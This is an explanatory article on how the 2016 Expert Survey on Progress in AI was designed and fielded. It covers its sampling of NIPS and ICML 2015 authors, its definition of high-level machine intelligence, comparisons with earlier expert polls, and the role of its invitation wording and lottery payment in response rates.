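# Design and fielding of the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

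## What the survey was and who ran it

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was a survey of machine learning researchers about when artificial intelligence would reach a range of abilities, from folding laundry to doing every human job, and what the consequences would be. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, an organization that studies the future of AI, ran it with three academic collaborators, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them answered an online questionnaire between 3 May and 28 June 2016. AI Impacts ran further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

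Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Their headline forecast is a 50% chance that within 45 years machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team calculated this by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so any given respondent, and possibly every respondent, may not have given that number. The usual summary, "researchers expect human-level AI in 45 years", omits which researchers the team asked and how it defined "human-level" for them.

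### The team, the ethics contact and the funders

In the paper, Grace's affiliations are AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Salvatier appears under AI Impacts, Evans under the Oxford institute, Dafoe under both the institute and Yale's political science department, and Zhang under Yale. The closing page of the questionnaire, which survives in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, has a different line-up. There Grace and Salvatier sign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, Zhang signs for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Evans's name is missing. (Grace is a co-founder of AI Impacts and leads its research team, according to Pillay (2024) in the magazine *TIME*.)

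When respondents learned who was behind the survey could have affected their answers. Some machine learning researchers had firm opinions about people who warn of AI catastrophe, and might have answered differently, or stopped answering, if they had known who was involved. The consent page names only one institution, Yale, and lists its Human Subjects Committee as the contact for questions about participants' rights. The questionnaire mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute only after the last question about AI, too late to affect the answers of anyone who first learned of its involvement there.

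The paper acknowledges financial and other support from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology) and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. It also credits Bostrom with inspiring the work. All of these backers took an interest in the long-run risks of AI, which fits with the questionnaire including questions about human extinction as well as laundry. Their interest doesn't show that the wording is biased, which has to be judged from the questions themselves.

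### What the team asked

Grace and her colleagues developed the questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. For the narrow tasks they also appealed to the public: Grace (2016), in a post of 30 March, requested examples of concrete things AI could not yet do, spread across the subfields of AI and ranging from nearly solved to very hard. The finished questionnaire had seven numbered parts, and each respondent received a random selection of its questions. The subjects were these:

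- When machines will be able to do all human work. Most respondents forecast this directly. Others first forecast the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then of an occupation they expected to be among the last to go, and only then of all occupations.
- How far the respondent's own research area had come since they entered it, as a fraction of the distance to human-level ability. From this one can extrapolate a date without asking for one.
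- When 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task in under a year if it chose to. Milestones include assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, writing a high-school history essay and proving publishable theorems.
- Whether an "intelligence explosion" is likely, that is, a runaway acceleration of progress once AI systems do most research themselves.
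- How good or bad the long-run impact on humanity would be. Respondents spread 100% over five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
- How much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half the researchers, half the funding or half the algorithmic progress, with less effort on training data, or with a smaller fall in hardware costs.
- Whether an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about AI systems with badly specified goals points at an important problem, and how much society should prioritize safety research.

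Other questions were about why people disagree on these matters and about the respondents themselves, including how much they had thought about the subject before.

One of the survey's two main definitions is that of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Without the first instruction, the word "every" might make HLMI permanently unattainable, because people would not accept a machine as a juror. The second limits the question to what machines can do, whether or not firms, laws and customers allow it, so forecasts of HLMI don't predict unemployment.

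Full automation of labor, the survey's other end point, comes "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than the people who do it now. The same two instructions apply. Respondents put a 50% chance of full automation at 122 years, so the 45-year figure applies only to the first end point. The gap is large even though Grace and colleagues call the two questions logically similar. If anything, full automation should come first, because the tasks that make up occupations are presumably only some of all tasks.

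### Why another survey

People had been polling experts about human-level AI for decades before 2016. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a review by AI Impacts that was later updated, lists twelve earlier surveys, beginning with the computer scientist Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 colleagues. Several were very small, including one from 2009 with 21 participants and one from 2011 with 35, both with participants from conferences for people with a special interest in human-level AI. The largest had 888 participants, drawn from an enthusiast's acquaintances.

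The best-known of the recent surveys was Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which sent a short questionnaire to four groups between late 2012 and the spring of 2013. Müller and Bostrom criticized earlier surveys for using small samples from particular groups, and others soon made much the same criticism of theirs. The last column below gives each group's median estimate of the year by which there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom defined it.

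| Group | Contacted | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
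| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The AGI group, people committed to building or at least thinking about machines with general intelligence, supplied 72 of the 170 answers (42%), which makes it hard to describe the sample as "AI experts" in general. Their median of 2040 is also the pooled median, while the other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 respondents from the most-cited list were leading experts in AI. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect optimism from AGI researchers: people who think a project will succeed soon are more likely to join it, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. But its review also concedes that these researchers probably have the most relevant expertise, so leaving them out wouldn't necessarily improve the sample.

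Non-response was also a problem. Müller and Bostrom's invitation to the most-cited authors said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the first of the conferences in the table, replied that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three people are too few to settle the matter, as Müller and Bostrom acknowledged.

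The computer scientist Oren Etzioni was also dissatisfied. In March 2016 he sent his own survey to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to test Müller and Bostrom's results. Grace and colleagues claimed a larger and more representative sample of AI experts than any previous study. The claim about size holds if one excludes the 888 acquaintances, who were not selected for expertise. It is harder to judge whether the sample was more representative.

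### A stricter definition

The definition also needed fixing. Müller and Bostrom defined a high-level machine intelligence as one that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wrote that, in hindsight, they might have said what "most" meant, and whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people follow. One expert objected that they could not say what a typical human is.

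Grace and colleagues made this definition more demanding by changing "most professions" to "every task" and requiring machines to do better than human workers, and more cheaply, rather than just match a typical human. A system that could do the work of two-thirds of professions about as well as an average employee, at ten times the wage, would count as HLMI under the 2012 definition but fall well short of the 2016 one. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) explained the change partly by a fear that earlier respondents had taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance.

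Much of the rest stayed close to the older questionnaire. Both surveys told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and both used a five-step scale from extremely good to extremely bad outcomes. On the 2016 question most like the older one, Grace put the median date for a 50% chance at 2057, compared with a range of 2035 to 2050 in previous surveys. She found the later date surprising after several years of fast progress in machine learning, but less so given the new definition. The team changed the definition and the kind of respondent at the same time, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much each change contributed to the later date. The team could have separated the two effects by giving the old definition to some randomly chosen 2016 respondents, but the questionnaire contains only the new one.

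### Four terms from survey research

That missing experiment is an example of random assignment, in which chance decides which questions or wording a respondent receives. If two randomly formed groups receive different wordings and their answers differ by more than luck would produce, the wording caused the difference. The 2016 team used this method heavily. Random assignment doesn't affect how respondents came to be in the survey, so it cannot make them representative of people outside it.

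A survey's target population is the group of people it is supposed to support conclusions about, and its sampling frame is the list from which the surveyors take the people they invite. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know what experts in AI thought, and one of their frames was a Greek association's mailing list. The title of the 2016 paper also refers to "AI experts", but the survey's frame was the authors at two conferences, so a leading roboticist who published only elsewhere that year would not have been invited.

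In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people contacted responded, a response rate the paper gives as 21%. Müller and Bostrom's overall rate was higher, at 31%, but a higher rate doesn't by itself make a survey better. Their figure combines 65% from the AGI conferences with 10% from the Greek association, and the high rate among enthusiasts helped skew their sample.

### Publication

AI Impacts' page on the survey is dated 14 December 2016, but the team held back its findings because it feared a journal would no longer consider them news. In May 2017 it posted the paper by Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, as a preprint, ahead of journal publication. The BBC, *The Economist*, *New Scientist* and others covered it immediately, and Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research, ranked it sixteenth among the most discussed articles of 2017. The *Journal of Artificial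 Intelligence Research* published the paper in July 2018, labeling it a "Viewpoint" and placing it in a special track on AI and society.

The paper covers only part of the data. Grace described a spreadsheet of 344 columns, more than half of them for free-text answers. She released further results on the organization's site, and Grace (2017), in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, announced figures for fourteen milestones beyond the eighteen she counted in the paper. The fullest account is now AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), last updated in March 2021. It gives the plain medians for each wording, while the paper mostly gives averaged curves. Grace compiled that page herself and warns there that her co-authors have not vetted much of its analysis.

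## Who counted as an expert: authors at NIPS and ICML 2015

The subtitle of the 2017 paper is "Evidence from AI Experts". There is no register of AI experts, so the team defined an expert as anyone who had published in 2015 at either of two machine learning conferences, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Grace and colleagues call these conferences "two of the premier venues for peer-reviewed research in machine learning".

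The survey's target population was AI experts in general, and its sampling frame was the authors at NIPS and ICML 2015. The team contacted 1,634 of these authors, all it could reach. A NIPS author whose address nobody could find was in the frame but never heard from the team.

The 2016 team tried to reach everyone on its list, as a census does. Most opinion polls instead survey a random sample, and their margin of error describes how much chance in the sampling may have moved the result. The team's main chart still has a 95% confidence interval, which it calculated by bootstrapping, or redrawing its own respondents at random 10,000 times and recording how much the average moved. The interval shows how much the forecast depends on which individuals happened to answer. It doesn't account for people who were never on the list, because the redrawing includes only respondents.

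### How much of the list the team reached

Baselight's *NIPS 2015 Papers*, a copy of a dataset from the data science platform Kaggle, has 403 papers and 1,078 authors. The survey team contacted 1,634 people, so at least 556 of them must have published at ICML but not at NIPS. The number is higher if the team did not contact every NIPS author.

Calculating the share of authors who were contacted requires the number of different people who published at the two conferences, which Grace and colleagues do not give. They describe their survey population as "all researchers who published" at the conferences and give 1,634 as the number of "authors we contacted", but they do not say whether those 1,634 were everyone who published there. They also do not explain how they found the email addresses.

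The teams behind later surveys gave more detail. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that in 2019 they contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2022 team randomly split the 2021 authors between its own survey and one run by others, then wrote to those whose addresses it could find in the conference papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys. The 2016 team may have worked in much the same way, without the earlier records, but this is a guess.

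The authors the team missed were probably not a random subset, though this matters little if it found nearly everybody. A professor with a home page is easier to email than someone who finished a doctorate, left the university and let the old address lapse. Dividing 1,634 by the number of distinct names in the two conferences' proceedings would show what share of authors the team found, but not which ones it missed.

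### What the rule selects and what it misses

Researchers qualified for the list by having at least one accepted paper. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2015 Venue Overview* lists 1,838 submissions, of which reviewers accepted 403, or 22%. Everyone who qualified through NIPS had therefore contributed to recent work that passed fairly selective review, and no one qualified on past reputation alone.

Each author counted equally as an expert, regardless of how much they had contributed. The Kaggle data contain 1,321 pairings of an author with a paper, a little over three authors per paper. After counting one pairing for each of the 1,078 people, 243 pairings remain, so at most 243 people had more than one paper at NIPS that year, and at least 835, or 77%, had exactly one. The statistician and machine learning researcher Pradeep Ravikumar had seven by Paper Copilot's count, but the rule still counted him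 once.

The papers range widely. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2015*, a list of the accepted papers, includes Faster R-CNN, a system for finding objects in images, and work by Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning. It also includes a model of the light from quasars, a method for combining brain scans from different people, and a paper on whether approval voting is the best use of approval votes. Some of these authors were trying to make machines do what people do, while others were applying machine learning to problems in astronomy or neuroscience.

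Roboticists are the most obvious omission, along with people in parts of AI that have their own conferences. The rule also leaves out company researchers whose employers don't let them publish, and anyone who spent 2015 writing a book or had a paper rejected. Since NIPS reviewers turned down 78% of submissions, a person's absence from the list in a single year is weak evidence against their expertise. (AI Impacts widened the frame to six publication venues for the 2023 round.)

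The gap in robotics matters more for questions about physical tasks. Three of the milestones need a robot body: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets. Between 28 and 35 respondents, drawn from machine learning authors, forecast each one. Whether a two-legged robot can win a race depends on motors, batteries and balance as well as on learning algorithms. Automating the work of surgeons and truck drivers, which the occupation questions cover, also depends on hardware.

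### Some hard cases

The rule counts a doctoral student who is one of four authors on one NIPS paper as an expert, on a par with the supervisor. This is partly justified, since students often do the hands-on work and know what current methods can and can't do. But they haven't been in the field long enough to see how it changes over many years. One question asked whether progress in the respondent's area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time there. The median career among respondents was six years, so the typical answer compared two three-year periods.

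A list without students would probably not have produced a very different date. Grace and colleagues tested whether a respondent's seniority (years since starting a PhD) or citation count predicted their HLMI forecast, and found no significant relation for either. In their regression, a respondent one standard deviation more senior than average expected HLMI to take about 10% longer, with a margin of error from roughly 15% less time to 40% more. A moderate effect is therefore possible, but it would still be small compared with the effect of where people had studied. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from North America expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as those with degrees from Asia. A team that wanted a stable headline date would have more reason to worry about which countries the people on its list came from than about how senior they were.

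The rule selected people by where they published, which only roughly matched what they knew. It usually left out senior roboticists, but Tomás Lozano-Pérez, known for his work on how robots plan their movements, qualified as a 2015 NIPS author. His paper there was about Bayesian optimization, a way of finding the best setting of something when each trial takes a lot of time or money. He was therefore included for a paper that wasn't about robots, while equally distinguished colleagues who had published only at robotics conferences were left out.

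The statistician Andrew Gelman, best known for Bayesian statistics and its uses in social science, appears in ML Anthology's list as a co-author of a paper on Stan, a software package for fitting statistical models. That made him an AI expert by the survey's rule. The questionnaire was written as if everyone who received it worked in AI. One question in the AI Impacts printout reads, "Which AI research area have you worked in for the longest time?" A statistician could answer "Bayesian computation", but the follow-up question, about how far the area has come towards "roughly human level abilities", makes little sense for a field whose software already does arithmetic that no human could.

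All of these people qualified under the survey's rule, which anyone can check against a public list. Such a rule will admit some odd cases, but if the survey team had decided who was a real expert, it could have been accused of choosing people for their views.

### A comparison with people off the list

Leaving out roboticists and many other AI researchers would matter little if they held the same views as the people surveyed. In the later version of their paper, Grace and colleagues test this with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* had criticized Müller and Bostrom's sample. Walsh surveyed authors from two general AI conferences, held in 2011 and 2015, and people in robotics, including fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among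 his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 survey.

Those dates are close, which makes it less likely that the team shifted its date by decades by limiting itself to two machine learning conferences. But the match is limited evidence, for several reasons.

The 2016 survey produced several answers, and 2057 is only one of them. It is based on the plain median when the team asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, which AI Impacts gives as 40 years. Respondents who were asked about particular occupations before full automation of labor gave a median of 90 years for full automation. Answers from people on the same list thus differed by about fifty years depending on the wording, while those of machine learning authors and roboticists differed by eight. If the team had compared Walsh's dates with the occupations answer, it would have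 found a large mismatch.

The definitions may not match either. Zhang and colleagues, who know of 19 surveys on the subject, including Walsh's, note that definitions of human-level AI varied from one survey to the next, and the 2016 definition was a demanding one. If Walsh's respondents had an easier target in mind and still named a slightly later date, they were the more pessimistic group despite the similar dates.

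Similar medians can also come from dissimilar groups. The aggregate HLMI forecasts of 2016 respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America were 44 years apart, and the survey's overall figure falls between the two. Another survey with a different mix of countries could reach a similar median for unrelated reasons. The comparison covers only one question, so it gives no reason to think that roboticists would agree about when AI will be able to fold laundry, or about the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

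### "More representative" and "representative"

Grace and colleagues' preprint claimed a "more representative" sample than any earlier study, but they later dropped the comparison and described it as "a large, representative sample". The later wording is in one respect a stronger claim, because a sample can be more representative than all earlier ones and still be unrepresentative.

Most of the team's evidence that the respondents were representative comes from comparing them with a random selection of people who did not respond. Everyone in that comparison had published at NIPS or ICML, so it can support the claim that the respondents resemble authors at the two conferences. For the broader claim that they resemble AI experts, the paper offers only the comparison with Walsh, which covers one median on one question.

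The preprint's comparative claim was easier to defend, at least in comparison with Müller and Bostrom's groups. Scott Alexander made that comparison on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017 and judged the new sample "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field". He disclosed in the same post that Grace was his girlfriend. Several years later he raised a different worry about the survey, that even an excellent cross-section of a field may not be especially good at predicting the field's future.

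### From author to forecaster

To treat the survey as evidence about when HLMI will arrive, and not only about what researchers think, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. People who published at NIPS or ICML in 2015 know the current state of machine learning.
2. The arrival of HLMI depends mainly on machine learning.
3. People who know the current state of a technology can tell roughly how fast it will advance.
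4. Averaging their forecasts removes much of what each of them gets wrong.

The safest of these claims is that the authors know the current state of machine learning, but it needs qualifying because an author's expertise is in a specialty. The team gave each respondent who received the milestone questions four of the 32 tasks at random, so an expert on speech recognition was as likely to get a question about LEGO as one about transcribing speech.

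In 2016, it was a reasonable but uncertain assumption that HLMI depends mainly on machine learning. However, the survey's definition also requires machines to do every task "more cheaply" than people, and whether a robot plumber is cheaper than a human one depends on manufacturing costs and wages as well as algorithms. Researchers don't need to know about manufacturing or wages to publish at NIPS.

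The argument is weakest when it moves from knowing the present to predicting the future, a problem Grace and colleagues raise themselves. They cite Philip Tetlock's long-term study of political forecasts, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations. They add that AI may look even harder to predict than politics because it relies on scientific breakthroughs. Tetlock's experts knew about politics but still predicted it poorly, and there is no obvious reason why machine learning researchers should do better in their own field. Their careers depend on producing new results, and they never receive a score for their long-range forecasts.

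In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander writes that many of the respondents had built a vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have considered the arrival of human-level AI in the survey's terms. The team's own data partly support this. Asked how much they had thought about when HLMI or something like it would be developed, 33% of respondents chose "very little" or "a little", and 39% chose "a lot" or "a great deal". Alexander suspects that people who haven't considered the question pick a date that sounds sensible, far enough away to be modest and near enough to be interesting. That would also explain why the results match Walsh's survey even if nobody in either group knows anything about the date, since AI researchers and roboticists presumably share a sense of what sounds sensible.

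In reply to the Tetlock problem, Grace and colleagues point out that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run progress has been "impressively regular" in many technologies, including computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. They report similar regularity within AI, in game playing, computer vision and programs that solve logical satisfiability problems (finding values that make a complicated formula true). Experts could use these trends in their predictions.

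Regular trends could make AI progress predictable, but that supports forecasting AI more than it supports asking experts. If progress follows a regular trend, anyone can extend the line, and crude extrapolation beat Tetlock's experts. The team would need some sign that its respondents were using the trends or adding something to them. Trends are also harder to use for HLMI. One can plot a vision system's error rate and project when it will reach the human rate, but nobody had a chart of performance on every task.

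Their other defense is averaging. It is well established, they write, that combining individual predictions can greatly improve on those of a randomly chosen individual, and they cite a large forecasting tournament of which Tetlock was one of the organizers. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, a part $b$ that everybody shares and a part that varies independently from person to person, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an error of $b$ plus an independent part with standard deviation

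$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the independent errors of 100 forecasters have a $\sigma$ of 30 years, averaging reduces that part of the error to 3 years. But if they all share an error of 20 years, because they read the same papers or all overrate their own field, the average is still off by 20 years. Averaging works best when people are wrong for different reasons, and recruiting only from two neighboring conferences does not select for such a group. It is also easier for an average to beat a random individual than to beat an extrapolation.

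The remaining defense, which Grace and colleagues note, is that respondents expected many milestones within ten years, so time would show how reliable individual experts were. Asking about these milestones was more honest than asking only about the distant future, but in 2017 it didn't yet provide any evidence of the experts' reliability.

The answers can be useful even to someone who rejects the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues value this population's beliefs partly for what they reveal about how AI development could go and what researchers may choose to work on. The NIPS and ICML authors don't need to be good forecasters for that purpose, as long as they are the people doing the work, which many of them were.

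### The quarrel over whose opinion counts

While the team was analyzing its data, a public argument broke out over which experts to ask. It began with Oren Etzioni's poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which he wrote up in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked only when "we" would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Of the 193 fellows, 80 (41%) answered. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

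Etzioni took this as a refutation of Bostrom. He argued that more than 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to his article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was one of the five people behind the 2016 survey, and its questionnaire had quoted Russell's argument about badly specified goals. They objected that Etzioni had asked only about a date and had inferred his respondents' views on the threat. Russell had himself answered the poll with "more than 25 years", and was startled to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom too thought the dates in his own surveys were on the early side. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had already asked the people who should really know. Of those who answered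 from his list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant arrival date for superintelligence does not rule out danger. A person can expect it in forty years and worry about it now. They pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring catastrophic climate change. Their appeal to the most cited researchers is weaker than it sounds, since only 29 of the 100 had answered, and "more than half" of 29 could be as few as 15 people. Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that his article had "offered unique data", but did not address the objection that the data were about something else.

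Neither side had polled the kind of people on the 2016 team's list. The association elects fellows for significant and sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years, so the median respondent to the 2016 survey, with a career of six years, was very unlikely to be a fellow. A NIPS paper shows that someone was active in the past year, not that they have a long record. Either can be defended as a mark of expertise, and the team's choice didn't settle which is better. The team avoided Etzioni's mistake by asking about dates and consequences in separate questions.

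A few people met both standards. Stuart Russell was among the fellows Etzioni polled, and ML Anthology lists him as co-author of a NIPS 2015 paper on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique. He was therefore one of the experts the survey team set out to reach. The questionnaire also asked some recipients whether an argument of his had merit.

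## The invitation and the payment

Grace and colleagues emailed the 1,634 authors but left the survey's content and goals out of the message, because they worried that researchers with strong views would be most likely to answer. If the email had mentioned human extinction, people who feared AI and people tired of hearing such fears would both have had a reason to reply, while those with no opinion would have had little.

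Müller and Bostrom had earlier taken the opposite approach. Their invitation gave the title of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". That was a fair-minded appeal to skeptics, but recipients could guess from the book's title what the survey was about and what Müller and Bostrom thought.

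Hiding a survey's subject lowers the response rate, because people are more likely to answer surveys that interest them. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, pooled randomized trials, 88 of them on electronic questionnaires. A more interesting topic raised the odds of a response (the number who respond divided by the number who don't) by 85%. At that rate, if 20% of people would answer a dull survey, about 32% would answer an interesting one. The 2016 team gave up some of this advantage so that interest in the topic would have less influence on who responded. A shorter invitation may have made up part of the loss, since an email that doesn't describe the survey can be brief, and in the same review a brief letter roughly tripled the odds of a response compared with a detailed one.

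The team published the questionnaire but apparently not the invitation email, so outsiders can't check how vague the email was, whose names appeared in it or what it said about payment.

### The consent page

People who clicked the link came to a consent page headed "2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI", so they learned the general subject before answering. But nearly any machine learning researcher might be willing to discuss that subject, and the page didn't mention the automation of all human work or the possibility of extinction. The team estimated a median completion time of 12 minutes, promised to keep responses confidential and told people they could stop whenever they liked. It also warned that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked for their "current best guesses", presumably so that careful people wouldn't leave because they didn't know the answers.

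Grace and colleagues describe the survey's short length, its confidentiality and the vague email as ways to keep people with strong views from dominating the sample. A 12-minute survey takes little effort, even for someone who doesn't care about the subject. In the trials that Edwards and colleagues pooled, the odds of a response were 51% higher for shorter electronic questionnaires.

Confidentiality protects people who might not want colleagues or an employer to know that they think AI could end badly. It is a weaker promise than anonymity, which Müller and Bostrom had offered. The 2016 team later compared individual forecasts with respondents' citation counts and seniority, taken from public profiles, so it must have known who gave which answer. In postal surveys, a promise of confidentiality raised the odds of a response by 33%. Unless the 2016 email also contained the promise, it could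 have affected only people who had already clicked through to the survey.

The next page asked for forecasts of HLMI or of the automation of occupations. Anyone who found the premise silly could still close the window, so the vague email only delayed the point at which people's opinions could affect whether they took part. The delay was still useful, because someone who has opened a survey and expects to finish in 12 minutes has some reason to continue. Respondents who were asked about extinction reached that question in the third of seven parts, after they had already put in some effort.

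*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, the survey software counted 95% of responses as finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. These figures suggest that few people quit after starting, but they would miss those who left at the first page if the software didn't count them as responses. The 2023 emails also described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and linked to earlier rounds. Recipients in 2016 had no earlier round to look up, so the vague email probably left them knowing less about the survey.

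### The last page

After the final question, the team thanked respondents, promised to send them results, and said it was sending $250 to every tenth person as thanks for finishing. Respondents could choose to be "recognized in print as an expert participant" and could ask to be invited to an upcoming Oxford survey on automation and jobs.

Naming participants in print costs almost nothing and may please people who like to be called experts. It is compatible with confidentiality, because the team needed each person's permission and a printed name would reveal only that the person took part. The offer came at the end of the survey, so it couldn't change the answers, but it also couldn't persuade anyone to start. In trials of electronic questionnaires, offering results in advance raised the odds of a response by 36%, but here the promise of results also came too late to persuade anyone to start.

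The team probably offered the payment in the invitation email. According to the 2017 paper, participants "were offered a financial reward for completing the survey", but AI Impacts' printout doesn't mention money on the consent page, and an offer on the closing page would have come too late to be an incentive. It is unknown whether the email gave the sum or the one-in-ten chance of receiving it. A recipient who read only "financial reward" might have expected a small certain payment, while one who read "$250" and missed the odds might have expected the full sum.

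### What the payment was worth

A one-in-ten chance of $250 is worth $25 on average, or about $125 an hour for a 12-minute survey. The team did not publish what it spent, but if all 352 respondents qualified, it made about 35 payments totaling about $8,800. These figures are calculated from the closing page and the number of respondents. The true total would be lower if some respondents didn't finish.

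The team could have given every respondent $25 for the same money. The paper doesn't explain why it preferred a few large payments. One practical reason may be that sending 35 payments abroad is much less work than sending 352. (The 2023 team used an outside company to pay people, and even so it could offer only charitable donations in some countries.)

### What research on incentives suggests

Surveyors get the most from money when they pay respondents in advance. In postal trials, according to Edwards and colleagues, enclosing the reward with the questionnaire raised the odds of a response by 53% compared with paying on its return. The usual explanation is that people who have received something feel they owe something back. But cash can't be enclosed in an email, and *Thinking about using a lottery to increase your response rate?*, from the University of Wisconsin Survey Center (UWSC),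 gives this as the reason researchers so often use prize draws on the web.

The center then randomly assigned 38,434 students to a guaranteed $5 gift card, a draw for four $500 prizes or a draw for twenty $100 prizes. The gift card produced a higher response rate than either draw, and the two draws did equally well. Similarly, Abdelazeem, Hamdallah and colleagues (2023), in *Does usage of monetary incentive impact the involvement in surveys?*, combined 46 randomized trials and found that money raised response rates by 25%, vouchers by 19% and lotteries by 12%. These are relative increases, so a 25% increase would raise a 20% response rate to 25%.

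This evidence suggests that a guaranteed $25 would have attracted more people than a one-in-ten chance of $250, but the Wisconsin draws are a poor comparison for the 2016 payment. Each draw had $2,000 in prizes, an expected value of well under a dollar per student if the three groups were about the same size, while the 2016 respondents' chance had an expected value of $25. A promised payment of that size does seem to raise response rates when it is certain. In a guide to incentives, Pforr (2016) cites a review of 32 studies in which promised payments of $15 to $35 had this effect.

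A $25 payment may influence machine learning researchers even though they often earn good salaries, because small payments have made doctors, who are also well paid and busy, more likely to answer surveys. *The effectiveness of recruitment strategies on general practitioner's survey response rates*, a systematic review, includes a 1997 trial in which £10 in cash tripled a doctor's odds of responding and £5 more than doubled them. A £10 donation to charity had little or no effect. In another trial, a draw for a weekend trip raised the odds by 31%.

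Sauermann and Roach (2013), in *Increasing web survey response rates in innovation research*, ran an experiment with a career survey sent to over 24,000 junior scientists and engineers, the closest match to the 2016 survey's population. A lottery with a large prize and a small chance of winning raised the odds of responding by 30%. Personalizing the messages, which costs almost nothing, raised the odds by up to 48%.

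If the 2016 reward also raised the odds of a response by 30%, about 285 people would have answered without it, so it brought in about 67 more at roughly $130 each. Göritz, in *Incentives in Web Studies*, found a smaller effect across 32 web experiments, where incentives raised the odds that people would start by 19%. With a 19% increase, the 2016 reward brought in about 46 people at roughly $190 each. Both estimates assume that recipients knew about the reward when they decided whether to respond.

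Göritz also combined 26 experiments on whether people who start a web survey finish it, and found that incentives raised the odds of finishing by 27%. In 2016, a reward for completion could therefore have given people who disliked the first question a reason to continue, at a point where the vague email no longer helped.

Money is much less certain to make a sample more representative than to make it larger. In theory it should help by giving people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer, but Pforr et al. (2015) found mixed effects on nonresponse bias in large German surveys, and the guaranteed $5 in Wisconsin attracted more students without making the sample more representative. Money can also replace one kind of selection with another, since a fixed sum matters more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at a technology company. In 2023, when everyone was eligible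 for the same reward, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

### Fewer, better-paid respondents or more respondents

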